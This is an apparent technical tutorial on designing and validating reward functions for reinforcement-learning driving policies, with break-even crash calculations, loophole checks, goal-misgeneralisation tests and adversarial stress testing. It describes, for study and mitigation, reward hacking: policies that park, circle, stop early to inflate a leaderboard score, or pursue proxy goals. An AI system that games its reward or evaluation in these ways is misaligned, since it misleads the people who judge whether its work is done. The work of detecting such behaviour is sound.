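Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only 5% of its penalty. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with the discount factor that training will use.

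The same comparison can expose a flaw in a single term. Suppose a term rewards the car in proportion to the share of the route it covers. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi, as most passengers probably would.

### The break-even crash rate

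The last two reward functions in the table rank the three drives correctly, but this does not mean that they are strict about crashes. To measure their strictness, Knox and colleagues imagine a policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. They then find the p at which driving and parking have the same average return:

G(park) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash and covers another half trip on the drive that ends in the crash:

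kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose trips are 1 kilometre long, arriving returns 10, parking returns 0 and crashing returns −10. Then p is 0.5, and driving has the same return as parking if the car crashes once every 1.5 kilometres. Any policy that crashes less often has a higher return than parking. If parking returns −5, perhaps because the reward penalizes time, p falls to 0.25 and the two returns are equal at one crash every 0.83 kilometres.

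Suppose the designer wants driving to earn the same total reward as parking, which is again 0, at one crash per million kilometres. The car then completes almost a million trips per crash and earns 10 for each trip, so the crash penalty has to be nearly 10 million.

The reward for turning at a junction breaks even at one crash every 0.11 kilometres, and the reward for driving through a crowd at one every 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix to the audit prints a return of −516 for the second crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full penalty gives the −2,342 in the table and the published figure of 1.02.)

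Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Under even the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

Some rewards from 2026 still use small collision penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives collisions a coefficient of 0.5 in a simple reward and 3 in a more complex one. How strict these penalties are depends on the reward for arriving. If arriving earned 1 point and each collision cost 0.5 points once, one arrival would offset two crashes.

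*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision replaces the reward for the whole stretch with −5, so the car gets no reward for progress it made just before the crash. Rewards from earlier stretches still count, and if they add up to more than 5, a drive that ends in a crash can score higher than staying parked.

### Does a large penalty teach the car to park?

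The usual objection to strict penalties is that a new policy crashes all the time. If each crash carries a penalty of 10 million, the policy soon learns to stand still and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and it stops affecting how policies are ranked once it ends. They also point out that no fixed lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without making the policy stop the car depends on how well the current policy drives.

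The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave demonstrating it to future work. The policies that parked under a collision-only reward in CARLA do not settle the question either, because that reward function did not reward reaching the destination.

Raising the penalty gradually also does not help if the policy never becomes good enough. The policies trained on the paired clear-road and collision descriptions crashed about once every 2.6 kilometres. With a penalty of 10 million, they would lose nearly 4 million points per kilometre, so parking would be the right choice. A designer who still wants the car to move can lower the penalty for training, but should keep the full penalty for judging whether the policy is fit to drive.

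Expressing every outcome in money would give the penalty a firmer basis. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for the value of preventing one death. If a 1-kilometre trip is worth $10 and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, the reward breaks even at one fatal crash per 1.16 million kilometres. Injuries, damage and broken traffic laws would also need dollar values, and Knox and colleagues found the cost of breaking the law particularly hard to define.

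### A score for agreement with people

The preference check says only whether a pair of drives is in the wrong order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, or gambles between drives, and the reward function's returns rank the same set. Without ties, the coefficient is

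(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as all the drives start from the same situations. Calculating it requires neither a trained policy nor a correct reward function for comparison.

In the team's driving example, arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the other returns 4 on average, so it ranks above parking. Suppose a person ranks parking above this policy but agrees with the rest of the order. Five of the six pairs then match, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That is fairly high, even though the reward function ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above one that stays parked. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so a designer should also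 check the pairs that disagree.

In a study, 11 practitioners were 41% more likely to pick reward functions that produced good policies when they had access to the coefficient. The task was simple and unrelated to driving, so the study does not show how well people would rank long drives in traffic.

### Loopholes and warning signs

To check for loopholes, the designer starts with a bad habit they have noticed or can imagine. They write down a drive that includes the habit, write a second version changed only enough to remove it, and compare the two returns. If the drive with the habit scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. For the robot that kept re-entering the circle around its goal, the return with the habit would have been higher by 3 points per loop.

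Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this sort in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had already removed them by trial-and-error tuning. They did identify one milder case. In the racing game, the reward subtracted the car's distance from the middle of the track, so the car stayed in the middle instead of taking the fastest line.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove satisfactorily. Such tuning can fit the reward to one training method, one set of roads and one length of training. The team that used paired descriptions likewise chose the narrow band for its image score by experiment, and the band suited some sizes of CLIP much better than others. Changing the reward after watching a policy is reasonable when the drives reveal something about what people want, or when the change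 affects only shaping that the designer has kept separate.

The remaining warnings are quicker to check. If a reward for progress ignores passengers, the policy can brake and accelerate harshly without penalty. Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car, which makes their combined effect harder to judge. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and step length, all of which others need to calculate the returns.

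### Three drives under LORD's reward

The comparison of crashing, parking and arriving also works for rewards computed from images, if the designer has typical scores for each situation. Ye and colleagues did not apply it to LORD, and could not have done so in Highway-env, where cars can't park and have no destination. The calculation below is therefore new, but it is based on their formula, 1 minus the similarity to a collision.

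Ye and colleagues show their rewards only in plots and examples, so the similarities here are assumptions: 0.2 for a parked car and for ordinary driving, and 0.3 at the moment of a crash. The trip is 1 kilometre long and takes 50 one-second steps, and the time limit is 60 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 24 × 0.8 + 0.7 | 19.9 |
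| Stay parked | 60 × 0.8 | 48 |
| Arrive, which ends the drive | 50 × 0.8 | 40 |
| Arrive and wait for the time limit | 60 × 0.8 | 48 |

LORD ranks the crash below parking, so it passes the check that seven older reward functions failed. But it ranks arriving no higher than parking, and lower if nearby traffic raises the similarity even slightly while the car is moving. Even a policy that drives safely therefore earns no more reward by setting off than by staying parked, which is consistent with the near-standstill of LORD's policies in CARLA.

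A bonus of 20 for arriving would raise that return from 40 to 60 and put the three drives in the right order. The break-even point would then be one crash every 2.8 kilometres, so some very dangerous driving would earn more than parking. To move the break-even point to one crash every million kilometres, the designer would also have to add a crash penalty of about 12 million. The difference of 0.1 that CLIP contributes at the moment of the crash is negligible compared with that penalty.

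### Ranking labelled pictures

The calculation for LORD assumed that the crash looked more like a collision than ordinary driving did. A reward network can score the two in the wrong order, and the designer cannot find this mistake by inspecting its formula. Image-based rewards therefore need a check beyond Knox and colleagues' eight. The designer collects and labels pictures of good driving, bad driving and merely odd scenes, scores them with the reward function and looks for pairs in the wrong order.

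Unusual but safe scenes test whether the network responds to danger or only to unfamiliarity. Examples include a carnival crowd behind barriers, a flooded field beside the road, and a recovery lorry carrying a wrecked car. Suppose LORD's formula gives an ordinary street 0.80, a crash 0.72 and the recovery lorry 0.70. The policy would then get less reward for following the lorry than at the moment of a crash. A test with only good and bad pictures would miss this problem, because the formula correctly scores the ordinary street above the crash.

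Ye and colleagues published a small version of this check, comparing one collision with one collision-free scene. The image, video and text versions of LORD all gave the collision the lower reward. One pair is too few to estimate how often the order is wrong. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing simulator, CLIP ranked 82% of pairs correctly on one track. At that accuracy, pairing each of 100 dangerous pictures with each of 200 safe ones would put about 3,600 of the 20,000 pairs in the wrong order.

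The highest scores among the bad pictures matter more than the average, because training steers the policy towards whatever scores well. If five crash pictures in a hundred score as high as a clear road, the average barely changes, but a policy may learn to bring about those situations. Matched pairs of good and bad scenes, like those used to train RELACS, are also useful for this check.

The designer should rank the pictures by the final reward as well as by the raw similarity. The paired-description reward cuts off its raw score at −0.03, so a mildly worrying scene and a severe crash can both set the target speed to zero. That reward also depends on the car's speed, so the designer should score each picture at a standstill and at several driving speeds. Short clips should replace single pictures for dangers that depend on movement.

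The pictures should show situations that a car could encounter. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, describe a problem with EPIC, an earlier method for measuring how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy. EPIC's comparison included physically impossible changes from one state to another. A learned reward function has not been trained on such changes, so its scores for them can be arbitrary and distort the comparison.

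Wulfe and colleagues compared reward functions using a model of how the world moves, which kept the comparison close to situations the reward had trained on. In two simulated tasks, dodging moving balls and controlling a robot arm, their measure predicted the performance of trained policies much better than the alternatives. Using the measure requires a trusted reward function to compare against. In a driving simulator, that could be a rule-based reward that uses the true positions of all vehicles. Comparing an image reward with it would help find the scenes where the two disagree.

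### Closing two loopholes in a trajectory score

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lu, Huang and colleagues described two loopholes they found by examining a reward's formula. The reward scores a planned path by its closeness to up to three paths that human raters have already graded, so its goal is not set in an image.

The original score depends only on where the car would be after three and five seconds, so the path can wander at any other time without losing points. It also uses only the best match among the graded paths, so a policy can specialise in whichever highly graded path is easiest to copy.

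Lu and colleagues closed the first loophole by checking the position after every second from one to five. For the second, they replaced the best match with a weighted average over all the graded paths. The weight of a path with grade y is

exp(τy) / (sum of exp(τy) over all graded paths)

where τ controls how strongly the higher grades dominate. The weights depend only on the raters' grades, so the policy cannot change them by moving its path. With τ = 0.3 and grades of 9 and 6, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29. Matching only the better path earns 0.71 × 9 = 6.4, and matching only the worse one earns 0.29 × 6 = 1.7. The original score would have paid 9 and 6.

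They trained policies on 338 driving sequences and tested them on another 100 with the original score:

| Reward in training | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.990 |
| Position checked every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted average, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

The score before reinforcement learning was about 7.7, so even the reward with both loopholes improved the policy. Most of the further gain came from the weighted average. Checking every second did not help by itself, but the test still used only the results at three and five seconds, so it could hardly have shown a benefit. The team used the 100 test sequences to choose the best version of each policy, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

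Another policy in the same work, trained with less varied manoeuvres, kept improving on the training sequences while its test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. But with only 338 sequences, a policy that had memorised the training scenes would show the same pattern.

Averaging could also create a loophole. Suppose two graded paths pass an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, and both have a grade of 8. If neither path gets credit for matching the other, each earns an average of 4. A path through the middle would hit the obstacle, but if it is close enough to get 60% of the credit for each graded path, it would earn 4.8. The original score would have ranked the paths correctly, with 8 for each graded path and 4.8 for the one that hits the obstacle. Whether this loophole exists depends on how quickly the credit falls with distance, and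 a designer can check by scoring the three paths before training.

### What later reviews found

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most driving rewards still added up their terms without giving safety priority over progress or comfort. Nine of the papers it reviewed left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The review repeats the problem of a car that earns more reward by crashing into an obstacle than by waiting behind it.

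The review found only one framework for validating reward functions, Knox and colleagues' set of checks. The review describes these checks as hard to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes software that automatically generates critical traffic situations. This is a fair criticism of the loophole check, which depends on someone thinking of the right bad habit to look for. It applies less to comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

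*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA and lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the persistent challenges. Designers add shaping because rewards are sparse, so the problem that led to many of the faults in the audit remains.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding weighted terms into one number is still common and often produces policies that violate safety requirements. Their method keeps the objectives separate and ranks them, so the policy considers comfort or progress only among actions that are about equally safe. This avoids having to choose a penalty of 10 million. In CARLA, it led to more successful drives and fewer collisions than the standard method they built on.

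A strict ranking of objectives can also keep the car parked. If safety always comes first, even a negligible gain in distance from other vehicles outweighs any amount of progress, and the safest action may be to stay still. The team therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective when they differ by less than a set tolerance. The designer still has to choose that tolerance, which determines how much safety the car may give up in order to move.

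## Testing a trained policy for unintended strategies

A reward function that passes every check before training can still produce an unwanted policy. The policy may exploit a loophole that the designer did not foresee, or it may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The designer therefore also has to test the trained policy. Its return and crash rate alone do not show what it has learned to do.

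### Pairs of measures

A policy can earn a high return by driving well or by exploiting a loophole in the reward. It can also earn one while pursuing a misgeneralised goal, as long as the test roads resemble the training roads. A low crash rate does not by itself show good driving either, since the policies that parked in CARLA had some of the lowest crash rates.

Crash counts are more informative when given with the distance driven. *TransFuser* (2022), which tests driving policies in CARLA, reports infractions per kilometre alongside route completion, the share of each route that the car covers. Both figures are necessary because a car that circles one quiet block for 50 kilometres without crashing has an excellent crash rate but completes no route.

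Route completion also helps interpret the return. If the return rises during training while route completion falls, the policy is probably earning reward for something other than the task. Yadav and colleagues' robot, which kept re-entering the circle around its goal, showed this pattern. If both figures stay low, the policy probably hasn't learned to drive.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automated such comparisons for games, simulated robots and grid worlds, but not for driving. One of its six detectors flags an episode when the ratio between the training reward and a separate measure of the true objective departs from its usual value. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the flagged episodes were real exploits, and the detectors found 81.7% of all exploits. The team built three of its 15 environments to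 provoke exploits. Exploits may be rarer in ordinary driving, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms there.

Multiplying two measures into one score can hide the problem again. CARLA's public leaderboard multiplied route completion by a factor that shrank with every infraction. With the values in *TransFuser*, each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. Suppose a policy hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 12-kilometre route:

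finish the route: 100 × 0.6¹² = 0.2 points

stop after 2 kilometres: 16.7 × 0.6² = 6.0 points

The policy scores almost 30 times as much by stopping early. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) identified this flaw in the score and proposed a corrected version. The leaderboard has since changed its penalty to encourage cars to finish their routes, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Checking route completion and infractions separately would have revealed the early stop without a new formula.

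### Moving the coin

Paired measures can show that something is wrong, but not which goal the policy has learned. To find out, testers separate the intended goal from whatever always accompanied it in training. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the end of the level, and their policy still ran to the end.

A policy that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect an invisible coin and used this as a baseline. The coin apparently had some influence, because their policy missed it somewhat less often than the baseline predicted. They separately counted runs in which the policy died or got stuck, because these show a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

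Moving the coin did not show whether the policy had learned to run right or to run to the tall wall at the end of every level. When the team made the wall passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far, which fits running right but not running to the wall.

Training also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. Anyone inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have concluded that the policy was heading for the wall.

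In another of their games, the policy earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. Similarly, a car that always had to overtake to arrive on time during training could learn to overtake even when it doesn't need to.

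### Roadworks in the wrong lane

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) ran similar tests on a driving policy in CARLA. The policy learned by imitating a rule-based driving program, not from a reward. It receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so a tester can easily move or remove a single object. On Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes, it had a driving score of 92.4 out of 100, the best of any learned planner in the comparison.

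When the team moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the policy still planned a path around an obstacle in its own lane. It also changed its path for roadworks beside the road. But it did not react when the team left the warning sign in the lane and removed the cones behind it. The policy had apparently learned to swerve when cones appear rather than to steer around whatever blocks the way.

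Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a similar dependence in a policy with a camera and a laser scanner. The policy moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks, and planned to return to its own lane as long as the camera could see the cones. Once the cones were out of view, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, although the laser scanner still detected them. Both policies were trained to imitate the same driving program, so their training data may have taught them to rely on cones. Both teams give examples of these failures but do not count how often they happen.

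Camera images are harder to edit than lists of objects, because a clumsy edit could itself confuse the policy. The tester can instead move the object in a simulator and render the scene again, or park the van in a different place on a test track.

### Five tests with a red van

Suppose a policy receives a photograph of a red delivery van and has to stop 10 metres behind the van. In training, the van always stood at the far end of the street. Each row of the table compares the intended policy with an unintended strategy that would have earned about as much reward in training.

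| Test | Intended policy | Unintended strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target halfway along the street | Stops behind the van | End-seeking: drives past the van to the end of the street |
| Swap the goal picture for one of a white van, with both vans present | Stops behind the white van | Fixed destination: stops behind the red van as before |
| Add a decoy, such as a red car parked closer | Passes the car and stops behind the van | Colour matching: stops behind the red car |
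| Hide the target behind a lorry for a few seconds | Keeps a safe distance until the van reappears | View-keeping: crosses the centre line to see the van again |
| Lower the camera from 1.5 to 1.2 metres | Stops 10 metres behind the van | Pixel matching: stops 8 metres behind the van |

The last row assumes the camera from the earlier examples, in which a point on the road 10 metres away appears 150 pixels below the horizon. With the camera lowered to 1.2 metres, a point at the same position in the image is 1,000 × 1.2 / 150 = 8 metres away, where 1,000 is the focal length in pixels.

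If the policy has no information about its camera's height, it may stop too close in this test for that reason rather than because it has the wrong goal. The test still shows which cue the policy relies on, because the van's width in the picture does not depend on the camera's height. A policy that judged distance by width would still stop at 10 metres.

As with the coin, the tester needs a baseline. If the street has four parking places and the van stands in one of them at random, an end-seeking policy passes a quarter of the tests by luck. It also helps to run a control, such as moving a rubbish bin instead of the van. If the car goes astray then too, the policy is probably sensitive to any change in the scene, and the tester learns little about its goal.

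A few successful drives do not prove much. If the car stops in the right place in 20 out of 20 drives, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Sliding along walls

Some shortcuts depend on the simulator rather than the target. Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, has a default setting that lets a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas a real robot would usually stop. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) tested how much this setting contributes to the success of policies that navigate to the place shown in a photograph.

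They trained policies in 72 scanned buildings and tested them in 14 others. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 metre of the goal. These are the success rates for four ways of comparing the current view with the goal picture:

| Comparison of the two pictures | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Embeds each picture separately | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Stacks them into one input | 83.2% | 44.6% |
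| Stacks them after rearranging small patches | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Compares them patch by patch, with pretraining | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Earlier researchers reported 92% success with the design in the third row, which seemed to show that a small network could learn to compare pictures from the navigation reward alone. Monaci and colleagues attribute most of that success to sliding. The pretrained network, which had already learned to estimate the position of one view relative to another, depended much less on sliding.

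Each row compares two policies, one trained and tested with sliding and one trained and tested without it. The fall from 83.6% to 31.7% therefore reflects both the loss of the shortcut and the harder training. To isolate the shortcut, the team turned sliding off and tested the policy that had trained with it. Its success rate fell from 83.6% to 54.6%, so 29 percentage points depended on sliding during the test. In most of the failures, the robot got stuck far from the goal and ran out of time.

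This policy still did much better than the one that had never trained with sliding, and further training without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7%. Monaci and colleagues suggest that sliding helped the policy learn because a robot that keeps getting stuck rarely sees the goal, so it gets little practice at comparing the goal picture with its current view. Sliding did not help the pretrained design in this way. When tested without sliding, that design succeeded in 59.5% of runs if it had trained with sliding and 81.7% if it had trained without it.

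The team also tested whether the networks had learned where the goal was. They used probing, which meant freezing part of each trained network and training a small second network on its output to predict the position and direction of the goal picture relative to the current view. For the design in the third row, the prediction was within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases after training with sliding, and in 31.9% after training without it. The pretrained network reached 96.8%, but it had been built for this task. Designs with better predictions also tended to navigate more successfully.

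Probing shows that a policy encodes information such as the direction of the goal, but not that it uses that information. A robot could still follow the walls until the goal came into view. Swapping the goal image halfway through a run would be a more direct test, because a robot that uses the image should change course.

Qu and colleagues let their cars pass through poles and fences that were missing from the policy's top-down images. Making these objects solid again, without retraining the policy, would show how much it relies on driving through them.

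### What attention can show

Many networks use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared these weights in three driving policies that had the same design and training data but different rewards. The policies received lists of vehicles, road points and route points, not images.

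The basic reward subtracted 1 for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. The minimal reward added 0.2 for progress and subtracted 0.2 for leaving the route. The complete reward also included small terms for comfort and speeding, and a penalty of up to 0.2 when the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. The team measured attention in 50 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, but tested the basic policy in only three of them.

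| Reward | Accuracy | Scenes | Attention to the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 3 | 7.1% |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 50 | 33.5% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 50 | 16.4% |

Attention therefore showed a difference that the accuracy figures did not. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that the route was almost irrelevant to the basic policy. However, the route makes up only 10 of the 280 inputs, so an equal share of attention would be 3.6%, and the basic policy gave it about twice that. To find out whether the route matters to the policy, a tester could give it a different route and watch whether the car turns.

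The team also reports that the time-to-collision penalty made the policy more vigilant. In calm traffic, the complete policy paid more attention to other road users than the minimal one in 16 of 26 suitable scenes. If each policy were equally likely to pay more attention in any given scene, the complete policy would do so in 16 or more scenes about one time in six. The reported average increase of 151% covers only those 16 scenes. The team compared only one trained policy per reward, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

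The complete policy paid more attention to other road users but did not drive more safely in these scenes. In eight of the 50, its drive ended early because of a collision or because the car left the road. The minimal policy had no such failures.

Attention shows what the network takes into account but not how the policy uses it, so it cannot establish what the policy is aiming for. A policy that tailgates and one that keeps its distance may both attend closely to the vehicle in front. Benabdelouahad and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that attention explains the policy's decisions.

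CoinRun gives another reason for caution. A map of the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The map matched the critic's preference for the wall, but the policy ran straight through the wall.

### Searching for crashes

All these tests depend on someone suspecting a particular strategy, but an automated search needs only a definition of failure and a list of things it may change. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a search for the most likely way a system can fail, and tests the search on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a car approaching a crosswalk.

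*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes the search loop for the same kind of scene. A search program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's sensors. The simulator applies it, moves the scene forward and checks whether a crash has happened or time has run out. The search program then receives a reward and chooses the next disturbance. Over many drives, reinforcement learning makes it better at causing crashes.

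Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this loop to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the search program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The search program's reward was

during the drive: log p(error) at each step

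at the end: 0 after a collision, otherwise −5,000 − 1,000 × d

where d is the shortest distance between the truck and another vehicle, in metres. The logarithm favours errors that are likely to occur. The distance gives the search program partial credit for a near miss. If the vehicles come within 2 metres of each other without touching, the final reward is −7,000.

| Method | Drives | Share with a collision |
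|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion search | 300 | 3.1% |

The diffusion search trains a model to generate sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those.

The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 drives with random errors of the same kind, which suggests a crash rate below about 0.15% under those conditions. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and its errors were much less likely than those found by the diffusion search. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the diffusion search's nine collisions to the planner. Avoiding the other four would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of.

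The weights in the search program's reward affect what it finds. In trial runs, raising the penalty for failing to cause a crash from 1,000 to 10,000 increased collisions from 72% to 96% of drives, but the errors the program used were far less likely to occur. The program also added errors to the right at first, although only errors to the left helped to cause the collision.

Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. A designer could use it to compare a policy trained with an image-based reward to one trained on true positions. Crashes that happen only with the first policy would be more likely to come from the image-based reward than from difficult traffic.

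### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Other searches change a nearby vehicle's path instead of the sensor readings. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) generate 32 possible paths for the vehicle and choose the one most likely to cause a collision, taking into account each path's plausibility and the policy's probable response.

Such a search can produce a crash that no driver could have avoided, for example when another car swerves into the policy's car from the next lane. This does not reveal a weakness in the policy. Mei and colleagues therefore ran a rule-based driver through each scene and gave it the exact future movements of the other vehicles. They counted a scene as solvable if this driver had no collision and covered at least 85% of the route. After they retrained the scene generator to favor solvable scenes, unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, out of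 roughly 15,000. The scenes remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. The check may reject scenes that a better driver could have handled, but every scene that passes has at least one safe solution.

The team then used the scenes to train policies in MetaDrive and tested them on 98 other scenes, in normal traffic and with an adversarial vehicle:

| Training scenes | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
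|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Solvable scenes, fixed difficulty ratings | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
| Solvable scenes, random choice | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable scenes, matched to the policy's weaknesses | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The second and third rows show why crash rates should be read alongside route completion. In normal traffic, the two crash rates are almost identical, but the policies in the third row completed about three percentage points more of their routes. This difference is not conclusive, because results varied by about as much between training runs.

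### Safe drives to the wrong place

A search for crashes will not reveal that a policy carefully parks behind the wrong van or never sets off. In both cases, the search produces no collisions, so the policy appears robust.

The designer can instead define failure as stopping at the wrong target. The search program could then choose where the van stands, where the lorry blocks the view, and the colour and position of the decoy. Its final reward could be 0 if the car stops behind the decoy, and otherwise

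−α − c × distance between the car's final position and the place behind the decoy

with α and c as fixed weights. As in the search for crashes, the logarithm of the probability would favour streets that a car might really encounter.

Such a search could find combinations that the table of five tests misses. For example, the policy might mistake a red car for the van only when the lorry hides the van and the sun is low. But the search can only vary what the designer has included. If the sun's position is fixed, the search cannot reveal that the policy follows shadows. The designer also has to specify the correct van in the simulator as an object or a location, and not only as a picture.

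### What a pass leaves unproved

| Test | What it can detect | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with distance and route completion | Parking, circling and giving up early | That the policy would pursue the right goal on different roads |
| Return with route completion | Loopholes that replace the task | That the policy does not also exploit loopholes on the way, such as cutting corners |
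| Moving, swapping or hiding the target, or adding a decoy | The unintended strategy that the tester had in mind | That the policy has no other unintended strategy |
| Switching off a simulator setting | Dependence on that setting | That the policy does not exploit other flaws in the simulator |
| Probing | Whether information about the goal is easy to extract from the network | That the policy uses the information |
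| Attention | Differences in which inputs the network weights most | That the policy uses those inputs for the intended purpose |
| Search for crashes | Rare crashes caused by the chosen disturbances | That other disturbances are harmless, or that the car goes to the right place |

A test also loses some of its value once the designer has used it to improve the policy. If a car drives past the moved van, the designer can move the van in training too, and results from CoinRun suggest that even a few such examples can help a lot. But if the policy then passes the same test, it may only have learned to handle moved vans. The designer should reserve some changes for the final test, such as a different street layout or an unfamiliar type of decoy.
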